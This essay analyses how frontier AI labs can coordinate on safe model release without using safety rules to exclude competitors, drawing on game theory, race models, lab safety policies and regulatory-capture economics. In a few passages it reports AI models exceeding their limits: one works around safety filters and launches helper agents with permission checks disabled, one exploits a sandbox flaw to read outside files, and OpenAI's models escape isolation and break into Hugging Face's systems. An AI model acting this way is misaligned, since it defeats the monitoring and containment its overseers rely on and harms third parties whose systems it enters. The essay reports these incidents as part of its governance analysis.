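# How frontier AI labs can coordinate on safe release without turning safety rules against competitors

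## What would frontier labs coordinate on, and how could that hurt a competitor?

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can coordinate on what they test, disclose and hold back before releasing a new model. The main argument for common rules is that a bad release by any lab, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, would also harm people who never bought anything from that lab. The main worry is that the labs compete for the same customers, and companies that write the rules for their own market can use them to decide who else gets to sell in it or to avoid competing with each other.

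### The companies

Three American companies led the field in late 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind). In mid-November they held the top three places on an index that combines nine capability tests, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. When the firm introduced the current version of the index on 27 October, Google's best model scored 50 and the leader, from Anthropic, scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 but ranked third. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, and each takes part in at least one of the joint arrangements described below.

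The developers closest behind the frontier labs publish open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, so the developers cannot recall them. Chinese firms make the strongest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap looks larger for hacking skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months, though with a different open-weight leader, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

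Any of these gaps could change. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Mid-size firms such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France compete more on speed and price than on peak capability. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists a Cohere model among the quickest to start answering and small coding models from Cohere and Mistral as the cheapest, but none of these models is among the most capable. These firms have smaller budgets for lawyers and testers, so a compliance cost that Google would hardly notice can determine whether they launch a product.

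### From the end of training to the public

A newly trained model goes through several steps before outsiders can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes these steps at one lab. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Anthropic saves snapshots along the way and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to let testers see what the model can do.

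Anthropic's staff use the model inside the company while monitors watch. The monitors caught it working around safety filters, or starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off, to finish a user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic runs most of the formal tests itself, on subjects from weapons and hacking to honesty. It also brings in outside evaluators and considers their findings when it decides whether to launch. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

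The government can also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, bring the number of labs to five. They cover tests before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

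An executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary step, described in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer may ask whether its upcoming model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

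A lab can also launch a model in stages. Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Fable, for everyone, has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, for organisations Anthropic has vetted, has looser safeguards. The company did the same with the next version in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An open-weight developer cannot stage access this way, because anyone with the weights has the whole model.

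All of this happens fast. Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so it was released no more than about three months after its last training data. On that schedule, a rule that adds a month causes a significant delay.

### Four degrees of cooperation

The mildest form of cooperation is sharing information about threats and incidents, which the labs already do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony to US legislators in June, its director, Meserole (2026), listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. They signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the dates in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards), attempts to break into or tamper with models, and "capabilities of concern", meaning things a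 model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the scope as narrow and the exchange as limited to member firms.

By February 2026, members had used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that this helped them secure their models. A lab that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can fix the weakness before anyone uses it on the lab's own customers, while a lab outside the agreement may find out later, or from an attacker. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, which would help xAI sooner than it would help a firm of Cohere's size. Developers may also share some information with governments. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers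 telling officials about a new capability or early test results, and asks for clearer legal protections for sharing.

Common standards go a step further, because a lab that adopts one gives up some freedom to do things its own way. The Forum has begun writing these too, with documents on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that both defenders and attackers might ask. A standard could hurt a competitor if its drafters had only their own kind of system in mind. Anthropic, for example, runs filters on its own servers to block dangerous requests. If a standard required such filters to stay on after release, a company that lets customers download its model's weights could not comply.

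A body that tests or certifies models would take over part of a lab's launch decision, at least if a bad result could stop a release. CAISI's agreements are voluntary and do not give it that power. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body to set standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

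The strongest degree of coordination is an agreement to delay or slow down. Labs could hold back one kind of model until they have fixed a known danger, or they could pace themselves by slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping training. Under either agreement, a lab gives up the chance to sell a better model sooner. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 12 September appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for common limits on the rate of progress.

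### One rule, two results

Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test until an accredited outside assessor has examined and approved it. The firms and figures that follow are also hypothetical.

A large lab submits a model that its own staff have tested for weeks. The assessor tries it on a copy of a hospital's computer network and asks it to speed up the nightly backup. The model does so by switching off the patient alarms, which were using the same connection. The lab's staff had never run a test like this. They spend a month retraining the model, and no hospital gets the faulty version.

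A small firm submits its only model in the same week. The assessment costs $4 million, which is 0.02 per cent of the large lab's yearly revenue of $20 billion and 10 per cent of the small firm's $40 million. The country has three accredited assessors, and the large labs have booked them for the next five months. When the small firm's turn comes, the assessor finds nothing wrong. By then the small firm's main customer has signed with the large lab, whose newer model is better, investors have stopped returning the firm's calls, and the public has lost a safe product and a lower price.

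The five-month figure is invented, but it is longer than the 93-day gap Raschka measured between the best open-weight model and the leaders. Some of the invented law's other problems also exist in the June executive order. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's response, and that developers have little means of disputing a "covered frontier model" label because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for the label. A company with several products on the market can tolerate that uncertainty far more easily than a company with one. The order's scheme is voluntary, which limits the damage, but no company could opt out of the invented law.

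In the example, the clause that bars release until the assessor signs both protects the hospital and puts the small firm out of business. The central difficulty with safety rules in a competitive market is that one rule can have both effects, and nobody can tell from its text why a lab proposed it. A lab worried about hospitals could submit the same draft as a lab worried about its market share. Even the people who wrote the draft may not know which worry mattered more to them, since a belief can be both sincere and profitable. If their motive did prove selfish, the rule would still protect the hospital.

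The details of a rule can matter a good deal. A fee proportional to revenue would have helped the small firm, and so would more assessors or a deadline for them to respond. But no one could tell from the text alone whether the drafter left these out carelessly or on purpose.

### Excluding outsiders and softening competition among insiders

The small firm in the example is harmed by exclusion. A rule, a membership list or a certificate makes it slower, more expensive or impossible for an outsider to sell, and customers lose whatever that outsider would have offered. The firms inside may still compete with each other as hard as before.

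Coordination can also do harm without hurting an outside lab, if the participating labs use it to compete less with each other. At present they compete hard. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis found that its price per token, the unit of text that labs charge for, was 25% below that of Google's previous model. It matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on coding work at $6.86 a task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 nine days earlier at a lower price than its predecessor. If the leading labs had agreed to leave six months between releases, their safety teams would have had far more time to test, but buyers would have waited until spring for the cheaper model, and the labs would have had less reason to cut prices.

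Milder cooperation can have the same effect to a small degree. For example, a lab can relax a little if it learns, through a warning about a dangerous capability, that its rival's next model is not far ahead. The Forum tries to limit this effect by keeping its scope narrow and using legal checks on what members exchange. Similar limits can't prevent it in a pacing agreement, because the agreement is meant to reduce racing. A competition lawyer might see harm to competition in the same slowdown that the agreement's supporters would call a safety benefit.

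The two harms can fall on different people. Exclusion hurts the outsider, but softer competition among the leaders may help it for a time, since their prices are easier to undercut and their slower progress makes them easier to catch. If the leading labs stopped improving and Moonshot kept improving as fast as they had, it would catch up in about three months. The leaders know this, so an agreement to slow down gives them a reason, whether they care about safety or sales, to want the same limits on everyone else, and their agreement then becomes a rule for outsiders too.

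Public argument often confuses collusion with exclusion. In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. A cartel usually means a group of rivals who agree not to compete with each other, but Gomez was mostly complaining about exclusion, meaning who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Including Cohere would partly address that complaint, but it would also add another company to the group whose members might agree to compete less.

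## Why is it hard for one lab to be careful alone?

A lab that holds back a model for more testing is the only one that loses sales and falls behind because of the delay, but everyone shares the benefit, including the rivals that did not wait. This is a collective action problem, because all the labs would gain if they all held back, yet each gains by releasing sooner.

### A game about a three-month delay

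Suppose two labs have each finished training a model and must decide whether to spend three more months testing it. Neither knows what the other will do. The table shows what each lab gets, with Lab A's result first. The numbers are invented and cover everything the lab cares about, from sales to its share of the damage from a bad release.

| | Lab B delays | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
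| **Lab A rushes** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B delays, A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by delaying. If B rushes, A gets 6 by rushing and 4 by delaying. Rushing is better by 2 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that rushing dominates. B reasons the same way, so both labs rush and get 6 each, when they would have got 10 each if both had delayed. This can happen even if both believe that the tests are worth doing.

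A reward for delaying changes the outcome only if it is worth more than 2, which is what a lab gains by rushing. With a reward of 3, a lab that delays gets 13 if its rival also delays and 7 if its rival rushes, compared with 12 and 6 if it rushes. Delaying is then better whatever the rival does. A fine of 3 for rushing would work as well.

Labs release models repeatedly, which gives them another way to hold back. Suppose each lab delays until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A lab that cheats gains 2 in the round when it cheats and loses 4 in every round after that. Whether cheating is worth it depends on how much the lab cares about the future. If it gives the next round a weight of *w*, the round after that *w*², and so on, the later losses add up to 4*w*/(1 − *w*). This is at least as large as the gain of 2 if *w* is 1/3 or more. Above that level restraint can last,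 but two labs that each expect the other to rush will still both rush.

The weight a lab gives to future rounds depends on how likely the contest is to continue, as well as on the lab's patience. If a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the next release will settle the whole contest, it can't give the round after that a weight above 1/2. A weight of 1/2 is still enough to keep the lab from cheating, as long as its rival would notice at once.

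B may not notice that A has cheated, because poor sales alone may not show whether A skipped the tests or just built a better model. If A's cheating stays hidden for two rounds, A gains 2 twice, and its losses start only in the third round. Restraint then requires *w*² to be at least 1/3, so *w* must be at least about 0.58. The lab with a weight of 1/2 would therefore break an agreement that it would have kept if cheating were visible immediately. If cheating stayed hidden for four rounds, the weight would have to reach about 0.76. An inspector who detects cheating sooner can make an agreement hold without any fine or change in the labs' priorities. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside a lab.

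The same arithmetic describes a price cartel. If "delay" becomes "keep prices high", each firm is tempted to cheat, and close monitoring deters cheating. A mechanism that helps labs keep a safety promise could therefore also help them keep a promise not to compete. The table leaves out the public, which loses when firms keep prices high but gains from a delay if the tests catch something serious enough to justify the wait.

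### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which measures how likely the team is to avoid a disaster. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and in a disaster every team gets zero.

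Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows both figures, and losing is worth nothing. The weaker team will cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win, since a small chance of a safe win is better than none. That brings its score close to 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger team can set its safety no higher than its lead of 0.3, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster.

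The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3 to overtake the leader. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a 30% chance of its own safe win no more than a 60% chance of a safe win by the leader. The risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, although neither team has become more skilled.

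Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities can each raise the danger. Information can do so because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. This complicates the case for verification, because labs need to see whether their rivals have done the promised tests, but it may be safer if they do not see how good their rivals' unreleased models are.

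The model simplifies a great deal. It has one race and one winner, and only the winner's safety level matters. Real labs sell several generations of models, and some precautions cost them money rather than time. The 2019 model in *To regulate or not* varies how far away the prize is. Safe developers pay a cost and advance at normal speed, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster. When the prize is only a few steps away, developers that ignore safety tend to win. This fits the repeated game, in which a lab has less reason to behave well if there may be no next round.

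The threat of disaster may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the catastrophe is. For example, if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, a lab faces the same disaster whether or not it releases its own, so only the prize affects its decision.

This reasoning fails if each additional release adds to the danger. Suppose that, in the two-lab game, every rushed release adds 3 to each lab's expected harm. A lab still gains an advantage of 2 by rushing, but it now has a net loss of 1, so it does better to delay whatever the other lab does. Self-interest can then favour restraint, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues for countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence. A government may count far more of the damage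 as its own than a company does, so the argument may not apply to labs. A lab's choice depends largely on how much risk it thinks its own release would add to the risk from models already available.

### What makes cooperation feasible

None of these numbers is fixed, and people can change some of them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful, and lose a lot if all cut corners. It also helps if a developer that is careful alone loses little, and if one that exploits a careful rival gains little. Askell et al. treat responsible development as a yes-or-no choice for simplicity, although they note that it comes in degrees.

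Each factor except trust corresponds to a number in the table, and changing one number can make another factor matter more. In the original game, trust doesn't help, because a lab does better by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will delay. Now suppose customers become wary of untested models, so that rushing alone brings 9 instead of 12. A lab then does best by making the same choice as its rival, so delaying is better if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to delay. If being careful alone also brings 5 instead of 4, perhaps because some customers are willing to wait, that threshold falls to one-half.

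In this version of the game, a lab that expects its competitors to race has good reason to race too, so the belief can be self-fulfilling. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore propose correcting mistaken beliefs about how competitors will behave. They also propose joint research, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to meet high standards.

### Rivals in the labs' own safety policies

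The three leading labs all publish policies on severe risks from their models, and all three policies take account of what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, meaning one that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI could adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system without comparable ones. The change must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and offer evidence that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

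The last condition would stop two labs with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But a third developer with weaker safeguards could still allow both to lower theirs. An open-weight developer could easily do this, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Open-weight models are so close behind the leaders that a rival release might soon meet the first part of OpenAI's test. OpenAI would still have to show that weakening its own safeguards added no meaningful risk, but it makes that assessment itself.

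OpenAI was already rewriting its framework on 1 September 2026, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's highest level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for customers. OpenAI accepted the overhead anyway, after its models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. This counts against the bleakest reading of the game, because it shows that a lab will sometimes accept a disadvantage to be careful,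 at least after it has seen what can go wrong.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) describes some protections whose "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Google writes that its adopting them would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is low enough to release a model, Google may also consider other public models. If those are equally capable and have few protections, "then the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept a level of security for a model's weights that matches what others apply to similar models.

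Google's wording is looser than OpenAI's because it does not require Google to announce that a rival's conduct has affected its decision or to stay more protective than that rival. But rivals' models are only one of several considerations, along with how well the protections work and how widely Google will release the model. The clause also predates the competition of 2026, since Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had almost the same wording the previous September.

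Both policies rely on the reasoning about shared disasters. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one more source may add little risk. That can be true of a single release, but if every lab reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others' models, and an attacker who finds one model well guarded can try the next. Later releases may also add risk by making the capability cheaper or giving attackers another set of safeguards to test for weaknesses.

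Anthropic made the largest change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next risk level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

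Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) now separates the company's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

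An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in light of its competitors' behaviour. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or greatly speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
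- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match any rival's protections that are clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost, but this promise does not necessarily include a delay.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so. Such a race resembles the two-lab game, and it may well be the most likely case. With models improving as fast as Google's did in the autumn of 2026, a leader would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up.

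The old pledge committed Anthropic to delay regardless of what its rival did, which in the game can leave the careful lab with a payoff of 4. The new promise to match careful competitors is closer to the strategy that sustains restraint when the game is repeated. But it depends on "strong evidence" about what happens inside other companies, so without good verification Anthropic may never have to act on it.

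Even a lab with no competitors would have found the old pledge hard to keep. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it blamed the science of testing as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. It added that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

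### The race to the top

The same company's chief executive also makes the best-known argument that competition can reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". A lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and then relies on "market-like forces" to spread it. Researchers want to work at a company they respect, so other companies copy the practice to compete for them. In the game, this would be a reward for care, and the argument succeeds if the reward is worth more than 2.

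Recruitment could give labs a reason to be careful. A researcher who joins the careful lab is lost to the careless one, so the careful lab gains and its rival loses. Suppose this lowers the payoff for a lab that rushes alone from 12 points to 9, and raises the payoff for a lab that delays alone from 4 to 7. Delaying is then the better choice whatever the other lab does. Once both labs are careful, neither has an advantage in hiring, but the fear of losing staff can still keep them careful.

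Amodei's argument is stronger than his evidence. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures for how many researchers chose Anthropic for this reason and names no practice that a rival adopted as a result. He says only, in one sentence, that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic with customers and the media. He also has an interest in the conclusion, because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models.

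The labs' own documents are better evidence that good practice spreads. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of the framework's reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies "within a few months" of its own. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Good practice seems to spread between labs, but not necessarily because of recruits or customers. Governments were also pressing for such policies, and Google's framework cites a British government document on the subject alongside Anthropic's policy.

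The cost of the copied practices also matters. Labs copied written frameworks, and Anthropic reports that some companies now filter requests about biological weapons much as it does. Anthropic introduced its own protections of this kind alone and "at reasonable costs". It doubted that it could do the same at higher levels, and it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. We would expect this if the market rewards care, but by less than a long delay would cost. The evidence does not settle how large the reward is. Figures on why candidates turn down job offers, or on whether customers stay with a lab that launches late for safety reasons, would help more than further anecdotes.

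Amodei says the Race to the Top strategy works better for the leading company, but grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a large lead allows the leader to be safer if it uses that lead for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But a leader also shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, which leaves everyone less time for testing. If the careful lab's example improves safeguards but also brings the next dangerous capability forward by six months, the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

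Besides relying on the Race to the Top, he proposes legislation to pace the frontier, and in the same essay he calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real". OpenAI also wants collective action among labs and government measures that "shift incentives" and "facilitate monitoring". In the two-lab game, those measures would change the payoffs and expose cheating sooner. They would also impose on competitors a cost that a careful lab already bears, so a careful lab has a commercial reason to support them even if its concern about safety is sincere.

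## How can a safety rule work as a weapon against competitors?

A large lab can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. If some of them leave the market or never enter it, the lab keeps more customers and may be able to charge higher prices. This can happen even when the rule is useful. Economists worked out much of this reasoning between 1971 and 1983, using examples from industries such as trucking, oil and liquor.

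### Why companies ask for regulation

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that industries often want rules rather than subsidies because new firms would appear and claim a share of any subsidy, whereas a limit on entry reserves the gains for existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. For instance, the board that regulated US airlines had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

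A rule can also hold back a rival technology without banning it. In the early 1930s, US railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states set stricter limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. But states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, so worry about road damage seems to have mattered too. The length of rail hauls, the quality of roads and the number of trucks on farms together explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks.

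Stigler did not expect the biggest firms to get everything they wanted. Small firms have votes and local representatives, so they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest refiners 3.8%. Official procedures also cause costly delays and let outsiders into the industry's affairs.

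Economists now associate the article with "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket praises the article but lists overclaiming first among its five main weaknesses. The criticism is fair, because Stigler's examples show only that industries sometimes obtain rules that suit them, not that they usually do.

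Few voters would support a rule whose only stated purpose was to protect established firms. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such a rule can pass anyway. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they remove the legal competition for a day. The Baptists make the public argument, and the bootleggers benefit without having to make one.

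Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing them. He also noticed that regulators like uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have cost much less. In AI, a regulator with few staff might likewise prefer one test for every developer, even if nobody had lobbied for it.

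Yandle later called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory cannot settle whether the Baptists are right about alcohol. It is also harder to apply to a lab, because a lab's motives may be mixed.

### When a costly rule pays for itself

A company can weaken its competitors by raising their costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes this as cheaper than driving them out by selling below cost, which loses money the company may never recover. The company can benefit even if no competitor leaves the market, because competitors with higher costs sell less, so it can immediately raise its price or take their customers. A compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while being "virtually costless" to the company that wants it.

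Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. At a price *p*, customers want to buy a total of D(*p*). The small firms supply S(*p*, *a*), where *a* measures how severe the rule is, and the dominant firm sells the rest:

*x* = D(*p*) − S(*p*, *a*)

A stricter rule reduces what the small firms supply at any price. The dominant firm can then sell the same quantity at a higher price, and it gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

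The price rise depends on how easily customers can do without the product. If the rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit and the dominant firm keeps its sales constant, the price in this model rises by about 1/(1 + *e*/(*s* × *f*)) dollars. Here *s* is the small firms' market share, and a 1% price rise cuts total demand by *e*% and raises the small firms' output by *f*%. With *s* at 40%, *f* at 2 and *e* at 1, the price rises by 44 cents, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If customers are more dependent on the product and *e* is only 0.25, the figure rises to 76 cents.

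Safety testing, by contrast, is mostly a one-off cost, which a lab pays once per model however many customers the model has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory focused on costs that vary with output. A one-off cost gives surviving firms no direct reason to charge more, so it affects prices mainly by making some firms leave the market or stay out of it.

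In the example of the invented law, the large lab has revenue of $20 billion and the small firm has $40 million. If full compliance costs each of them $20 million a year, the large lab spends 0.1% of its revenue and the small firm spends 50%. The small firm closes, and so do others like it. If the large lab can then raise its prices by 0.5% without losing sales, it collects an extra $100 million a year. After compliance costs, it is $80 million a year better off than it was without the law.

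More generally, a firm gains from a costly rule if

price rise per unit × units sold > its own cost of compliance

The large lab would break even by raising prices only 0.1%. It might not need to raise them at all if enough of its former competitors' customers switched to it. If it kept half of any new revenue as profit, $40 million of new business would cover the cost.

But prices may not rise. If the large labs mostly compete with each other, losing a few small firms will hardly affect what they can charge, and each will have spent $20 million for little benefit. The leaders were still undercutting each other heavily in November 2026. A rule that removed the strongest open-weight models would probably raise prices more, because many companies can host the same model and compete on price. A competition authority should therefore worry more about a rule that excludes the leaders' closest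 substitutes than about one that burdens many tiny firms, even if the tiny firms complain more.

The example also assumes that compliance costs both firms the same amount. According to surveys reported by MIT Sloan, complying with the EU's data protection law cost small and midsize firms $1.7 million and large ones up to $70 million. The smaller firms may still have paid a larger share of their revenue, but a cost that grows with a company's size is less likely than a fixed cost to drive small companies out.

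### What a revenue exemption changes

Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting those below a revenue limit, as some AI laws do. For example, the $20 million rule could apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% of revenue | 0 |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0 |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
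| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The $40 million firm now stays in business and keeps competing, so the large lab may pay its $20 million and get nothing back. The exemption hurts the firm with $510 million, which has to compete against a slightly smaller firm that pays nothing and a much larger one that can easily afford the cost.

Suppose this middle-sized firm makes a 10% profit before compliance costs. At $490 million in revenue, it earns $49 million. At $510 million, it earns $51 million but must spend $20 million of that on compliance. It needs $690 million in revenue to earn $49 million again. If it can't grow that much in one step, it may do better to turn customers away or sell itself to a large lab.

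The large lab might welcome the exemption. The smallest firms are numerous and attract sympathy, so exempting them removes much of the opposition to the rule. If the firms that hold down the large lab's prices have revenues just above $500 million, the lab loses little from the exemption. Lawmakers could avoid a sudden jump in costs at the limit by phasing in duties as revenue grows, or by paying for part of the testing at firms that have just crossed it.

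### Where AI rules could favour a large lab

The delay caused by a safety test can cost a company more than the test itself. If every new model needs a three-month review, leaders and newcomers wait equally long, but the leaders can sell their older, approved models in the meantime. A newcomer with $30 million, no product on sale and costs of $5 million a month would spend half its money during the review. Reviewing a newcomer's first model sooner would reduce this disadvantage without making the test any easier.

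An open-weight developer could not obey a law that required it to recall a dangerous model or monitor how customers use it. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can do both, and may already be paying for the monitoring. Such a law closely resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that excludes a competitor and costs its sponsor almost nothing.

The same inability is also the main safety objection to releasing a dangerous model's weights, so the requirement could be justified even if it excludes competitors, depending largely on which models it covers. A recall requirement for every general-purpose model would ban open weights altogether, including models that could do little harm. Lawmakers could instead let developers release weights if testers remove the safeguards and find that the model still gives no serious help with an attack. Many open-weight models could pass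 this test, and the models that failed would be the ones that most needed a recall.

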